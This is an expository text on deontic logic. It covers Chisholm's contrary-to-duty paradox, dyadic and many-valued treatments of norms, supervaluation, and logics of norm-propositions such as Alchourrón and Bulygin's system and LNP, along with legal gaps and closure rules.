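The sentences are consistent, and none follows from the others. Sentence 3 is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies once Jones has violated his obligation to go. With g for "Jones goes" and t for "Jones tells them", sentences 1 and 4 are Og and ¬g. The conditionals in 2 and 3 can take only two forms in SDL, with O in front of either the whole conditional or its second half.

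| Sentence 2 | Sentence 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| O(g → t) | ¬g → O¬t | contradiction |
| O(g → t) | O(¬g → ¬t) | sentence 3 follows from sentence 1 |
| g → Ot | ¬g → O¬t | sentence 2 follows from sentence 4 |
| g → Ot | O(¬g → ¬t) | both conditionals are redundant |

The combination in the top row is closest to Chisholm's wording. From Og and O(g → t), K gives Ot. From ¬g and ¬g → O¬t, modus ponens gives O¬t. But by D, Ot implies ¬O¬t.

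Writing sentence 3 as O(¬g → ¬t) avoids the contradiction, but g → (¬g → ¬t) is a tautology, so Og already implies O(¬g → ¬t) by inheritance. Og also implies O(¬g → t), so the formula gives Jones no guidance on what to do if he stays at home. Writing sentence 2 as g → Ot fails because a conditional with a false first half is true in textbook logic, so ¬g alone implies both g → Ot and g → O¬t.

Two kinds of detachment conflict here. In factual detachment, an obligation follows from a conditional norm and the fact that its condition holds. In deontic detachment, it follows from the conditional norm and an obligation to bring the condition about. Factual detachment yields a duty for Jones not to tell, and deontic detachment yields a duty to tell, so a theory that allows both without restriction contradicts itself.

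Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn tried to repair SDL by adding a second operator for what holds in all sub-ideal worlds, where not everyone does as they ought. They define something as obligatory if it holds in every ideal world and fails in some sub-ideal one. Tautologies are then no longer obligatory, and Chisholm's sentences are consistent. But the Jones in Chisholm's sentences now goes to help and does not tell his neighbours in every ideal world, a result that Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot called the "pragmatic oddity". To avoid it, Libal and Pascucci (2019), in *Automated reasoning in normative detachment structures with ideal conditions*, read sentence 1 as "in ideal circumstances, Jones ought to go", and suppose that something prevents him from going, so that he has no actual duty to go. This reading works if Jones's car has broken down, but not if he can't be bothered to go.

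### The best of the remaining worlds

In response to Prior, von Wright stopped building conditional obligations out of O and → in 1956 and introduced a dyadic operator, one that takes two formulas: O(q/p) means that q is obligatory given p. The operator lacked a convincing semantics until 1969, when Bengt Hansson supplied one by ranking the possible worlds from better to worse. According to Parent, Hansson was apparently the first to do so explicitly in print.

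David Lewis explains the idea in *Semantic analyses for dyadic deontic logic* with a robbery. It ought not to happen that someone robs you, so it ought not to happen that someone robs you and someone then helps you. But given that somebody has robbed you, someone ought to help you. The robbery rules out the best worlds, and the best of the remaining worlds are those where someone helps you. In general, O(q/p) is true when q is true at all the best worlds where p is true. An unconditional obligation Oq is O(q/⊤), where ⊤ is any tautology, so it holds when q is true at all the best worlds.

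The definition works only if some p-worlds are best. If the p-worlds got better and better without end, none would be best, and O(q/p) would be trivially true for every q. *A Note on Nesting in Dyadic Deontic Logic* (2017) therefore requires every non-empty set of worlds to have at least one best member. Spohn (1975), in *An Analysis of Hansson's Dyadic Deontic Logic*, gave axioms for Hansson's semantics and proved them sound, complete and decidable. Later logicians have varied the conditions on the ranking, such as whether it is transitive and whether it compares every pair of worlds. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) collects results that match axiom systems to these conditions.

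For Chisholm's case four worlds are enough. From best to worst:

1. Jones goes and tells them.
2. Jones goes without telling them.
3. Jones stays at home and does not tell them he is coming.
4. Jones stays at home after telling them he is coming.

Let the actual world be either of the two where he stays at home, so ¬g is true. In the best world he goes, so Og is true. In the best world where he goes, he tells them he is coming, so O(t/g) is true. In the best world where he stays at home, he does not tell them he is coming, so O(¬t/¬g) is true. All four sentences are true in the actual world, so they are consistent.

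The four formulas are also independent. Swapping the two worlds where Jones stays at home makes only O(¬t/¬g) false, and swapping the two where he goes makes only O(t/g) false. Moving the world where he quietly stays at home to the top makes only Og false. If the actual world is one where he goes, only ¬g is false. Prior's problem about commitment also disappears, because even if stealing is forbidden, the best worlds where you steal need not be ones where you commit adultery.

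Jones is not going, but in the best world of all he tells his neighbours he is coming, so Ot is still true. O¬t is false, because factual detachment is invalid on this semantics. James Forrester's example gives a good reason to reject factual detachment. If Doe is going to kill his mother, he ought to kill her gently. With factual detachment, the fact that he is going to kill her would imply that he ought to kill her gently and, by inheritance, that he ought to kill her. But rejecting factual detachment also raises a problem, since a conditional obligation is not much use if nothing ever follows from it when its condition holds.

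The usual compromise is to allow detachment only when the condition is unalterable: □p ∧ O(q/p) → Oq. If it is now too late for Jones to go, the rule correctly implies that he ought not to tell his neighbours that he is coming. But O(¬g/¬g) is also true, since the best worlds where he stays at home are worlds where he stays at home, so the same rule implies that he ought not to go. One can reply that "ought" now compares only the worlds still open to him, but no formula about those worlds expresses the complaint his neighbours have against him.

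Some linguists and philosophers raise a different objection, that O(q/p) is a single unanalysed operator, so the theory does not explain how "if" and "ought" combine to give a conditional obligation its meaning. Angelika Kratzer proposes instead that an "if" clause restricts the set of worlds that "ought" ranges over. If Jones does not go, he ought to do whatever he does in the best of the worlds where he does not go. This gives "if" a separate role, but mostly the same conclusions follow as from the dyadic operator.

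SDL's other problems remain. If p holds in all the best r-worlds, so does p ∨ q, so O(p/r) implies O(p ∨ q/r). An obligation to mail a letter therefore still implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, which is Ross's paradox. The best worlds cannot contain both p and ¬p, so two conflicting promises still cannot both be binding. Permission is again the absence of a contrary obligation, and "you may work or relax" still does not imply both that you may work and that you may relax.

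### Are truth values to blame?

Denying norms truth values mostly doesn't avoid these paradoxes. Ross originally aimed his paradox at logics of imperatives, which have no truth values. Suppose that one order follows from another when every way of satisfying the first satisfies the second. Then "Post the letter or burn it" follows from "Post the letter", and you would satisfy an order by burning the letter. This is worse than Ross's paradox in standard deontic logic (SDL), where Hansen's reading at least makes the conclusion harmless. The same test also reproduces the explosion. You can't satisfy both "Meet Jones" and "Don't meet Jones", so every order follows from the pair.

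Both problems come from the idea that a requirement is whatever holds in every world in some set, or in every way of complying. Sven Ove Hansson's *Semantics for more plausible deontic logics* (2002) argues that avoiding the paradoxes means giving up this idea. It proposes starting instead from the principle that anything better than something permitted is also permitted.

Chisholm's puzzle would also remain if norms were treated as orders. Someone could tell Jones, "Go and help them; if you go, tell them; if you don't go, don't tell them." If he stays at home, we still have to decide whether he is under an order to tell them. The redundancy in SDL comes from the truth table for "if", which makes a conditional true whenever its first part is false. The same problem arises without norms. The table makes "If Jones goes, the bridge will collapse" true when he stays at home, but his staying at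 home does not make the ordinary English sentence true.

Free choice permission is a less clear case. A passer-by can say, "You may park here or across the road, I forget which," but an attendant who is granting the permission cannot. SDL's reading of "or" fits the passer-by's report but not the attendant's grant, so treating the grant as a statement leads to some error. But a passer-by who leaves out "I forget which" also conveys that the driver may choose, and then the puzzle arises for a sentence that everyone agrees is true or false.

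Truth values for norms seem most doubtful when nobody has issued any norms. For any ordinary act p, O¬p ("p is forbidden") is then false, so its negation is true. SDL defines that negation as permission, so every ordinary act counts as permitted. Von Wright objected in 1967 that logic alone does not establish that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. He stopped defining P in terms of O and kept only the principle that whatever is permitted is not forbidden, but the formulas of his revised systems still had truth values.

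## Does a third truth value or a gap solve the problem?

Unlike SDL, some logics let a formula be neither true nor false. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz published the first explicit system of this kind in 1920, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Valued Logic*. If orders and prohibitions have no truth value, perhaps they belong in such a logic.

### Kleene's tables

Let N stand for "neither true nor false". Some logicians regard N as a third truth value and others as the absence of one, but as Hazen and Pelletier (2017) point out in *K3, Ł3, LP, RM3, A3, FDE, M*, this makes little formal difference. Either way, one needs rules for formulas with a part that is N. The American logician Stephen Kleene gave two sets of rules, which logicians now call strong and weak. In both, ¬p is N when p is N, and otherwise "not" works as usual. They differ over "or":

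| p | q | p ∨ q (strong) | p ∨ q (weak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T |
| T | F | T | T |
| F | F | F | F |
| T | N | T | N |
| F | N | N | N |
| N | N | N | N |

The order of p and q makes no difference, and p → q is short for ¬p ∨ q.

Kleene was thinking of computations that may never finish. Suppose one program tests whether p is true and another tests whether q is true, but the second never finishes. If the first program finds that p is true, we already know that p ∨ q is true, which is why the strong table has T in the fourth row. A procedure that waits for both programs never gives an answer, which produces the weak table. *Multiple-valued Logics* describes both options.

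The Russian logician Dmitri Bochvar devised the weak tables independently in 1937, while working on logical paradoxes. He took the third value to mean "meaningless" or "paradoxical". *Finite Hilbert systems for Weak Kleene logics* (2024) explains that a sentence with a nonsensical part then counts as nonsense too, so a formula has the value N whenever any part of it does.

With either set of tables, if p is N, then ¬p and p ∨ ¬p are also N, so the law of excluded middle is not always true. No other formula built with these connectives is always true either, including p → p, because a formula is N whenever all its atoms are.

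To define consequence, a logician designates some of the values. An argument is valid if the conclusion has a designated value in every interpretation where all the premises do. In textbook logic, only T is designated. If only T is designated for the strong tables too, modus ponens is valid, but no formula is a logical truth. If N is designated as well, the result is the Logic of Paradox, whose supporters read the third value as "both true and false". Now p ∨ ¬p always has a designated value, but modus ponens fails. When p is N and q is F, both p and p → q are N, so the premises have designated values and the conclusion does not. Hazen and Pelletier quote Solomon Feferman as saying that "nothing like sustained ordinary reasoning" is possible in either logic, though they think adding a better conditional can help.

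### Filling the gaps in every possible way

Van Fraassen's 1966 paper, the source of the Mortimer example, introduced a method that keeps excluded middle. A completion assigns T or F to every sentence that has no truth value, and the textbook tables then determine the values of longer formulas. A formula is true if it is true on every completion, false if it is false on every completion, and otherwise has no truth value. Philosophers call this method supervaluation and call a formula supertrue if it is true on every completion.

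Suppose that "Mortimer is a man" (p) has no truth value. One completion makes p true and ¬p false, and another does the opposite. Both make p ∨ ¬p true, so it is supertrue. But p ∨ p is true on only one, so it has no truth value. In both formulas, "or" joins two sentences that have no truth value, so no truth table for "or" could give both results.

Some critics find it unacceptable that "p or q" can be true when neither p nor q is. They insist that if "either p or q" is true, then EITHER p OR q must be true. Jamie Tappenden calls this "the objection from upper-case letters", as *Supervaluationism and Its Logics* (Varzi 2007) mentions.

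List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, give a more systematic reason for accepting the method. They suppose that several two-valued readings of a language compete, and ask how to combine them into one overall verdict. They prove that supervaluation is the only way to meet five conditions:

- The method works whatever the readings are.
- Whatever classically follows from overall truths is also an overall truth.
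- If the readings agree about everything, their verdict stands.
- The overall verdict on a sentence depends only on what the readings make of that sentence.
- Every reading can make a difference.

The strong Kleene tables violate the fourth condition. Every reading makes p ∨ ¬p true, but Kleene's tables make it true overall only if the readings agree about p, and N otherwise. A defender of Kleene can reply that the value of a sentence should depend on the values of its parts, so the fourth condition is the one to reject.

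### True, false, both or neither

In the 1970s Nuel Belnap and J. Michael Dunn developed a logic with four values. Belnap imagined a computer that answers questions from a database to which several people contribute. They may have told it that p is true, that p is false, both or neither. *Qualitative reasoning in a two-layered framework* (2022) illustrates this with a notice about a lost dog. Going by the notice, "the dog is a golden retriever" is only true and "the dog is male" is only false. The notice gives 5 October as the date of the loss but also contradicts it, so "the dog was lost on 5 October" is both true and false. The notice does not mention a place, so "the dog was lost near the city theatre" is neither.

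Writing B for "both", the tables are:

| p | ¬p | p ∨ T | p ∨ B | p ∨ N | p ∨ F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | F | T | T | T | T |
| B | B | T | B | T | B |
| N | N | T | T | N | N |
| F | T | T | B | N | F |

A disjunction is true if at least one part is true, and false if both parts are false. B ∨ N is therefore T. The first part is true, so the whole is true, and the second part is not false, so the whole is not false.

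The designated values are T and B, the two that include truth. If p is N, then p ∨ ¬p is also N, so excluded middle is again not a logical truth. The advantage is that a contradiction doesn't entail every formula. When p is B and q is F, both p and ¬p have designated values but q does not, so one user's mistake about p doesn't make the computer infer q.

### Where gaps work well

"Mary has stopped smoking" and "Mary has not stopped smoking" both seem to imply that Mary used to smoke. In two-valued logic one of them must be true, so it would be a logical truth that Mary used to smoke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits van Fraassen with this argument. If both sentences lack a truth value when Mary has never smoked, each can imply that she used to smoke without that being a logical truth. The same solution suits "The king of France is wise", since it and its negation both seem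 to imply that France has a king.

Longer sentences are harder to evaluate. Suppose that Mary has never smoked but can run a marathon. "If Mary used to smoke, she has stopped" seems acceptable, and the strong table gives it T, but the weak table gives it N. "If Mary has stopped smoking, she can run a marathon" seems as defective as "Mary has stopped smoking" on its own. The weak table correctly gives it N, but the strong table gives it T. So neither table is right about both sentences.

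Vague words in statutes are another good case for gaps. H. L. A. Hart made famous the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A lorry is clearly a vehicle and a walking stick clearly is not, but a child's scooter might be a borderline case that a court has to settle. List and colleagues describe a nineteenth-century case in New York where an inspector of fish oil demanded $75 for inspecting three casks of whale oil. The defendant objected that whales are mammals, but the court followed the everyday usage that counted sea creatures as fish. If the law allowed both readings before the ruling, "Whale oil is fish oil" had no truth value until then.

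Supervaluations suit such cases better than Kleene's tables. Here a completion is an acceptable way of drawing the line around "vehicle". Suppose a child's scooter and an electric scooter are both borderline cases, but the electric one is closer to being a vehicle. Then no acceptable line includes the child's scooter and excludes the electric one. "If a child's scooter is a vehicle, so is an electric scooter" is therefore supertrue, and a lawyer could rely on it before any court has ruled on either scooter. Both of Kleene's tables give this conditional the value N, because its two parts are N.

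All these sentences are truth-apt. Even "Scooters are forbidden in this park", said by a passer-by, is a norm-proposition, a statement about the law, and it would have had a truth value if the council had defined "vehicle" precisely. Imprecise drafting can therefore leave such a statement without a truth value, but vagueness is not the reason for denying that the ban itself is true or false.

### Giving norms the value "neither"

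Nobody designed these logics for norms, and Hazen and Pelletier explicitly set commands and obligations aside, but one could let some atoms stand for norms and give them the value N in every interpretation. In Jørgensen's inference, "Keep your promises" and "Keep this promise" then have the value N, and "This is a promise of yours" is true or false.

If T is the only designated value, the inference is valid, because its premises never all have designated values. For the same reason, "Break this promise" validly follows from the same premises, and "The moon is made of cheese" validly follows from "Close the door". Defining validity as truth preservation already led to this absurd result, and adding the third value has not removed it.

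If N is designated too, a norm always has a designated value, so it follows from any premises, and "Snow is white, so close the door" becomes valid. A third option is to rank T above N and N above F, and require the conclusion to rank at least as high as the lowest premise. Valid inferences must then preserve both truth and non-falsity, the two requirements that van Fraassen distinguished.

| What validity preserves | From one norm to any other | From a norm to any statement | From any statement to a norm |
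|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | valid | valid | invalid |
| Non-falsity | valid | invalid | valid |
| Both | valid | invalid | invalid |

The statements in the table are like "Snow is white", which could be true or false. The last definition separates norms from statements of fact. But on all three definitions every norm follows from every other, so "Close the door" implies "Don't close the door".

The problem arises whichever values are designated. If all atomic norms have the same value in every interpretation, replacing one with another never changes the value of any formula. So an argument's validity cannot depend on which atomic norms it contains. Adding a fourth value makes no difference if the norms all share one value, whether N or B. Belnap's logic is more useful for norm-propositions. If one statute forbids parking in a street and another denies that parking there is forbidden, a legal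 database can record both without implying that murder is legal.

Conditional orders also cause a problem. If "If it rains, run" has the form ¬p ∨ n, where n is the order to run, the strong table makes it true on every dry day, and it is strange that dry weather could make an order true. The weak table avoids this by making the whole conditional N whatever the weather. Bochvar justified that table by saying that a sentence with a meaningless part is meaningless, but "Run" is meaningful, so his justification does not apply here. One could say instead that a sentence is not truth-apt if any part of it is not, which is plausible for conditional orders. But then "If it rains, run" has the same value as "If it rains, stand still", and each implies the other.

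### Supervaluations and norms

Supervaluations look more promising, because completions can give different norms different values. Whether they solve the problem depends on how one defines validity. An argument is globally valid if its conclusion is supertrue whenever all its premises are. It is locally valid if its conclusion is true on every completion where all its premises are true.

Varzi notes that the two definitions usually give the same result for arguments with a single conclusion. They can give different results when an argument contains the word "definitely". Whenever "A scooter is a vehicle" is supertrue, "A scooter is definitely a vehicle" is too, so the inference from the first to the second is globally valid. It is not locally valid, because in a borderline case the first sentence is true on some completions and the second is false on every completion.

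The two definitions also give different results if norms never have truth values. They usually give the same results because in some situations only one completion is acceptable, so nothing has a gap. There are no such situations if norms always have gaps. Some completion always makes "Close the door" false, so the order is never supertrue, and anything follows from it under global validity, just as it did with Kleene's tables and T designated. But "Close the door or don't close it" is supertrue, although it consists entirely of orders.

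Local validity gives much better results. "Close the door, so the moon is made of cheese" is invalid, since a completion can make the order true while the statement is false. To check Jørgensen's inference, let p be "this is a promise of yours" and n be "keep this promise", and suppose that "Keep your promises" implies p → n. Every completion that makes p → n and p true also makes n true, so the inference is valid. The inference from the same premises to "Break this promise" is invalid, because a completion can make the premises true and that order false.

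But we would get the same results from textbook logic by pretending that norms are true or false. Timothy Williamson and others object to local validity because supertruth plays no part in it. Varzi replies that people often want to reason from premises that may have no definite truth value, and that supertruth doesn't help them do so. This reply is reasonable for vague words, where each completion sets a boundary that speakers could have chosen. But when a completion gives "Close the door" the value "true", no sharpening of the order's words and no change in the world would make it true. Unless someone explains what this value represents, it is hard to see why a person who has received the order should care whether an inference preserves it.

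The other problems with treating norms as true or false also remain. For example, it is locally valid to infer "Post the letter or burn it" from "Post the letter", and to infer "Sing" from the negation of "If you sing, dance".

One could give norms values that distinguish between them on some basis, such as "in force" and "not in force", and designate the first. But *Truth Pluralism and Many-Valued Logic* (Strollo 2021) discusses a common objection to a similar proposal for theories on which sentences about different subjects are true in different ways. The objection is that designation seems to be just a generic kind of truth. Likewise, a formula that is designated exactly when a norm is in force behaves like the statement that the norm is in force. One can reply that validity may preserve something other than truth, but must then explain what that is and why an argument should preserve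 it.

### Deontic logics with more than two values

Some logicians have built deontic logics in which the values do vary. Wang, Song and Tojo (2022), in *On Three-Valued Modal Logics*, ask whether an agent is obliged to do an act A and whether the agent is allowed to do it, and combine the answers into three values. A is T if the agent must do it, F if the agent may do it or leave it undone, and U if the agent must not do it. An act that is obligatory but not allowed also gets U, such as a soldier killing an enemy, which they count as immoral even if it is a duty. Only T is designated. The modal operator □ expresses time in this logic, so □A is T if the agent must do A at all later times.

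None of these values is a gap, because U means that an act is forbidden and both questions that determine the values have definite answers. The formulas therefore describe which acts are obligatory, allowed or forbidden, and do not represent norms that lack truth values.

Wang and colleagues use the weak Kleene tables, with U in place of N. This blocks Ross's paradox. If posting the letter is obligatory and burning it is forbidden, "post it or burn it" has the value U, so it does not follow from "post it". But U means that it is forbidden to post or burn the letter, so you would do something forbidden by posting it, even though posting it is obligatory.

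Negation gives worse results. The negation of T is F, so if paying your taxes is obligatory, not paying them is optional. The negation of U is U, so if stealing is forbidden, not stealing is forbidden too. The first result makes more sense if ¬A means "A is optional" rather than "refrain from A". Then ¬A has the value T exactly when A is allowed but not obligatory. But the logic then has no obvious way to express a duty to refrain from something, and every legal system contains such duties.

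Coniglio, Fariñas del Cerro and Peron (2018), in *Modal Logic With Non-deterministic Semantics*, keep the question of what ought to happen separate from the question of what does happen. This gives six values:

| | Actually true | Actually false |
|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | T⁺ | T⁻ (violation) |
| Merely permitted | C⁺ | C⁻ |
| Forbidden | F⁺ (violation) | F⁻ |

The three values in the "actually true" column are designated. Negation swaps true with false and obligatory with forbidden, so if driving safely is obligatory and you do it, "you do not drive safely" has the value F⁻. This treatment of negation is more sensible than a table that makes omitting a duty optional.

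The semantics is non-deterministic because a table may allow more than one value for a compound formula. To explain why, Coniglio and colleagues give the example of John, who takes Peter's sheep, smokes a cigarette and does not pay for the sheep. Taking the sheep, smoking and paying are each permitted. "If John smokes, he pays" and "If John takes the sheep, he pays" are both false, but only the second describes an obligation, which John has violated. The values of a conditional's parts therefore do not determine its value. When the first part is C⁺ and the second is C⁻, the table allows either T⁻ or C⁻, and each valuation assigns one of them.

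In this system □ does mean "it is obligatory that". □A is actually true when A has the value T⁺ or T⁻, and actually false otherwise. All tautologies are true, but they need not be obligatory, because the system lacks SDL's rule of necessitation. In this respect it resembles von Wright's 1951 system. Ross's paradox still arises, because if A has either of the obligatory values, so does A ∨ B, whatever the value of B.

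Again there are no gaps, since every formula is either actually true or actually false. Coniglio and colleagues give the imperative "Drive safely" as an example of a sentence with one of these values, but it can be actually true or false only if it stands for the statement that somebody drives safely. The value T⁻ then means that this person is obliged to drive safely and does not. That is a fact about the driver and the rules, and the order itself has no value in the system.

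## What follows from a statement that a norm exists?

Someone who thinks that norms are neither true nor false can still use ordinary logic, as long as every premise and conclusion is a norm-proposition, such as "The council has forbidden parking here". The hard part is working out what such statements imply. In standard deontic logic (SDL), the council has permitted anything it has not forbidden, and if it has made two rules that nobody can follow together, everything is obligatory.

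### Where "not" can go

Alchourrón proposed separate logics for norms and for norm-propositions in 1969, and developed them with Bulygin in 1973. Åqvist (2008), in *Alchourrón and Bulygin on Deontic Logic and the Logic of Norm-Propositions*, reconstructs both. The logic of norms is essentially standard deontic logic (SDL), with Op and Pp standing for the norms themselves. The logic of norm-propositions adds to it an operator N for what some authority has laid down. If the authority is a town council, NOp means that the council has issued a norm that p ought to be the case.

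This leaves three places for "not". Let p be "shops close on Sundays".

| Formula | What it reports |
|---|---|
| ¬NOp | The council has not ruled that shops must close on Sundays |
| N¬Op | The council has ruled that shops need not close on Sundays |
| NO¬p | The council has ruled that shops must not close on Sundays |

If the council has never dealt with Sunday trading, ¬NOp is true and the other two are false. So the absence of a norm that obliges p does not imply that a norm obliges not-p.

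In Åqvist's semantics, some possible worlds are compatible with everything the council has ruled, and each of these has its own ideal alternative worlds. NOp is true when p holds at every ideal alternative of every compatible world. If the council has not ruled on Sunday opening, shops ought to close on Sundays in some compatible worlds and ought to stay open in others, so neither NOp nor NO¬p is true when p is "shops close on Sundays".

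The legal philosopher Joseph Raz used the same distinction to argue against the common doctrine that a legal statement is true exactly when some source, such as a statute, establishes it. *Legal Gaps and their Logical Forms* (Barbosa and Schang, 2024) sets out the argument. Here Sp means "a source establishes that p".

1. p ↔ Sp, the doctrine
2. ¬p ↔ S¬p, the doctrine applied to ¬p
3. ¬p ↔ ¬Sp, from 1
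4. ¬Sp ↔ S¬p, from 2 and 3

By line 4, if no source establishes that shops must close, some source establishes that they need not. Raz rejected this as untrue of legal practice, since legislatures do not list in statutes every duty that they decline to impose. Navarro (2011), in *Permisos, enunciados normativos y proposiciones normativas*, reports a general view that the existence of a norm makes a statement such as "Driving faster than 110 km/h is forbidden" true. Raz's argument suggests that this view works only for positive statements, since "Whistling is not forbidden" can be true without any norm about whistling.

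### Two kinds of permission

In a chapter of Hilpinen's *New Studies in Deontic Logic* (1981), von Wright called it a classic problem of legal theory whether permission is something "over and above" the absence of a prohibition, and said opinions were still very much divided. With norm-propositions, we don't have to choose, because we can distinguish two kinds of permission. An act is weakly permitted if no norm forbids it (¬NO¬p), and strongly permitted if the norms grant permission, explicitly or by implication (NPp).

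The difference matters when the law changes. Suppose a national statute on parks does not mention cycling, and a town then bans cycling in its own park. The ban ends a weak permission without contradicting the statute. If the statute had said that people may cycle in parks, the ban would contradict it.

When a code is silent about an act, the act is weakly but not strongly permitted. Von Wright kept the principle that whatever is permitted is not forbidden. This may hold for the norms of a rational authority, but it is not true of reports about real codes, which may permit and forbid the same act. Alchourrón and Bulygin found such conflicts unsurprising, pointing out that a legislature usually enacts a civil code of four to six thousand provisions all at once.

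Their logic allows for such mistakes to a limited extent. NOp and NO¬p can both be true without implying every formula, but they do imply NOq for every q. This is because Op → (O¬p → Oq) is a theorem of SDL, and anything that follows in SDL from what the council has ruled also counts as ruled. In Åqvist's semantics, no world is compatible with contradictory rulings, so every formula that begins with N is then trivially true. A conflict between an obligation and a permission has the same effect. Beirlaen and Straßer (2013), in *Two adaptive logics of norm-propositions*, object that no judge would accept that a code with one conflict in it makes everything obligatory. They note that von Wright came to question the use of SDL inside N for this reason.

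### A park code with a conflict and a gap

Beirlaen and Straßer's own logic, LNP, has no operator N. Instead, Op means "there is a norm to the effect that p is obligatory", and Pp means that p is strongly permitted. LNP's novelty is its use of two negations. It uses the classical ¬ outside O and P, because a norm either exists or doesn't. It uses a weaker negation, ∼, inside them, because a code may require both p and ∼p, or deal with neither.

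A model has an actual world, where everything is classical, and one or more further worlds accessible from it. At the accessible worlds, p and ∼p receive their values separately, so a world can make one of them true, both or neither, much like Belnap's database. "And" and "or" work as usual, ∼∼A has the same value as A, and ∼(A ∧ B) has the same value as ∼A ∨ ∼B. The clauses for the operators look familiar:

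- OA is true at the actual world when A is true at every accessible world.
- PA is true at the actual world when A is true at one or more accessible worlds.

An argument is valid if, in every model where its premises are true at the actual world, its conclusion is also true there. O and P cannot occur inside one another, so OPp is not a formula.

Suppose that a badly drafted park code contains two rules. Visitors must keep their dogs on a lead, and visitors may let their dogs off the lead. The code does not mention cycling. With p for "visitors keep their dogs on a lead" and q for "visitors cycle", a full description of the code includes Op, P∼p, ¬Pq and ¬P∼q. Two accessible worlds are enough to make all four true:

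| | p | ∼p | q | ∼q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | true | true | not true | not true |
| w₂ | true | not true | not true | not true |

Op is true because p is true at both worlds, and P∼p is true because ∼p is true at w₁. Neither q nor ∼q is true anywhere, so the code permits neither cycling nor refraining from it. (No real situation has the same dogs both on and off the lead. The accessible worlds keep track of what the code says, and are not ways for the park to be.)

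In SDL, Op and P¬p contradict each other, so every formula follows from them. In Alchourrón and Bulygin's logic, the code would make cycling compulsory. In LNP, Oq is false in this model, so Oq does not follow from the conflict about dogs.

LNP expresses the gap about cycling as ¬Pq ∧ ¬O∼q, meaning that no norm permits or forbids cycling. Beirlaen and Straßer consider having such a formula an advantage of LNP, because Alchourrón and Bulygin defined a gap only indirectly, as the failure to derive a permission or a prohibition. But Åqvist's version of Alchourrón and Bulygin's logic can also express the gap, as ¬NPq ∧ ¬NO¬q, so LNP's real advantage is how it treats conflicts. LNP also makes O(q ∨ ∼q) false here, so a code that does not deal with cycling does not require people to cycle or not cycle. In SDL, every code requires this.

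The park code also shows that neither kind of permission implies the other.

| Act | Strongly permitted | Weakly permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a dog on a lead | yes | yes |
| Letting a dog off the lead | yes | no |
| Cycling | no | yes |

Jorge (2020) uses First Degree Entailment, a close relative of LNP's inner logic, for the same purpose, and presents the result as a refutation of Ronald Dworkin's thesis that legal questions have a single right answer. A logic alone cannot refute that thesis. It can show that a description of a code with gaps is consistent, but Dworkin could reply that the law also includes unwritten principles that settle what the statutes leave open.

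### "Whatever is not forbidden is permitted"

Lawyers often deal with silence by means of a closure rule. The best known comes from criminal law, under the maxim *nullum crimen sine lege*, "no crime without a law". In the language of LNP it is

NC: ¬O∼A → PA.

The park code does not forbid cycling, so NC gives Pq. It does not require cycling either, so NC also gives P∼q. Visitors then have strong permission to cycle and strong permission not to. These results contradict ¬Pq and ¬P∼q, so a code cannot have gaps if NC is true of it. NC does not remove the conflict for dog owners, because one rule still obliges them to use a lead and another permits them not to.

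NC is not a law of logic, since some codes do have gaps. As Bulygin put it, whether a legal system is complete is an empirical question that depends on its contents. Barbosa (2023), in *Autointegração Jurídica*, gives the example of the Prussian code of 1794, whose more than 16,000 provisions were supposed to give judges an answer to every case. A special commission dealt with the most difficult cases, but judges still had to go beyond the text in some others. A legislature can complete a code much more easily by enacting a closure rule, and NC then becomes true of that code because of a norm in it.

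Even so, an enacted closure rule can introduce a contradiction into a code. Alchourrón and Bulygin give an example, which Barbosa reproduces in abstract form. Suppose a code forbids cycling on Sundays when there is a market and leaves it optional on Sundays when there is not. The code is consistent and covers every Sunday. But it contains no general prohibition on cycling on Sundays, so the closure rule permits cycling on all Sundays, including market Sundays, when the code forbids it. To avoid this, Alchourrón and Bulygin apply the rule only to cases described in terms of all the properties the code treats as relevant.

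They also pointed out that the rule is limited in practice, because a judge must first establish that the code does not forbid the act, even by implication. If the code is written in first-order logic, which has "all" and "some" as well as the connectives, no mechanical procedure can always show that a statement does not follow from the code.

The Italian legal philosopher Norberto Bobbio thought that every specific norm comes with a closure rule. Barbosa and Schang explain this with a no-smoking sign in a lift. The sign comes with an "exclusive" norm that permits everything else, such as whistling, and an "inclusive" norm that extends the ban to similar acts, such as smoking a pipe. For Bobbio, a gap is a case where it is unclear which of these two norms applies, as it might be for burning incense. Barbosa and Schang object that this turns a missing norm into a choice between two norms.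 The objection is fair, but Bobbio's account does explain why closure rules settle fewer disputes than they seem to, since someone has to decide how far the ban extends before a judge can conclude that the sign does not forbid incense.

### Assuming that the code is in order

LNP avoids explosion, but it also invalidates some intuitive inferences. Suppose that visitors to a museum must pay at the gate or show a pass, and that they must not pay at the gate. It seems to follow that they must show a pass. With r for "visitors pay at the gate" and s for "visitors show a pass", this is the inference from O(r ∨ s) and O∼r to Os, which LNP does not validate. If r and ∼r are both true at an accessible world, both premises can hold even though s is not true there. Contraposition fails too, so O(r → s) does not imply O(∼s → ∼r). Modus ponens remains valid inside O, as does the inference from OA and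 OB to O(A ∧ B). Ross's paradox also remains, since Op implies O(p ∨ q).

Beirlaen and Straßer recover the lost inferences with an adaptive logic, which assumes that the code is in order until the premises show otherwise. It treats two kinds of formula as abnormal: P(A ∧ ∼A), which signals a conflict about A, and ¬O(A ∨ ∼A), which signals a gap. Here A is always an atom. A proof may assume that an abnormal formula is false, but it has to record the assumption:

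1. O(r ∨ s), a premise
2. O∼r, a premise
3. O(s ∨ (r ∧ ∼r)), from 1 and 2
4. Os ∨ P(r ∧ ∼r), from 3
5. Os, assuming that P(r ∧ ∼r) is false

Suppose that someone finds another rule in the code, Or, which says that visitors must pay at the gate. Together, Or and O∼r imply P(r ∧ ∼r), so the assumption in line 5 is false and Os no longer follows. This is sensible, because a visitor who pays at the gate complies with the first rule without showing a pass. In textbook logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

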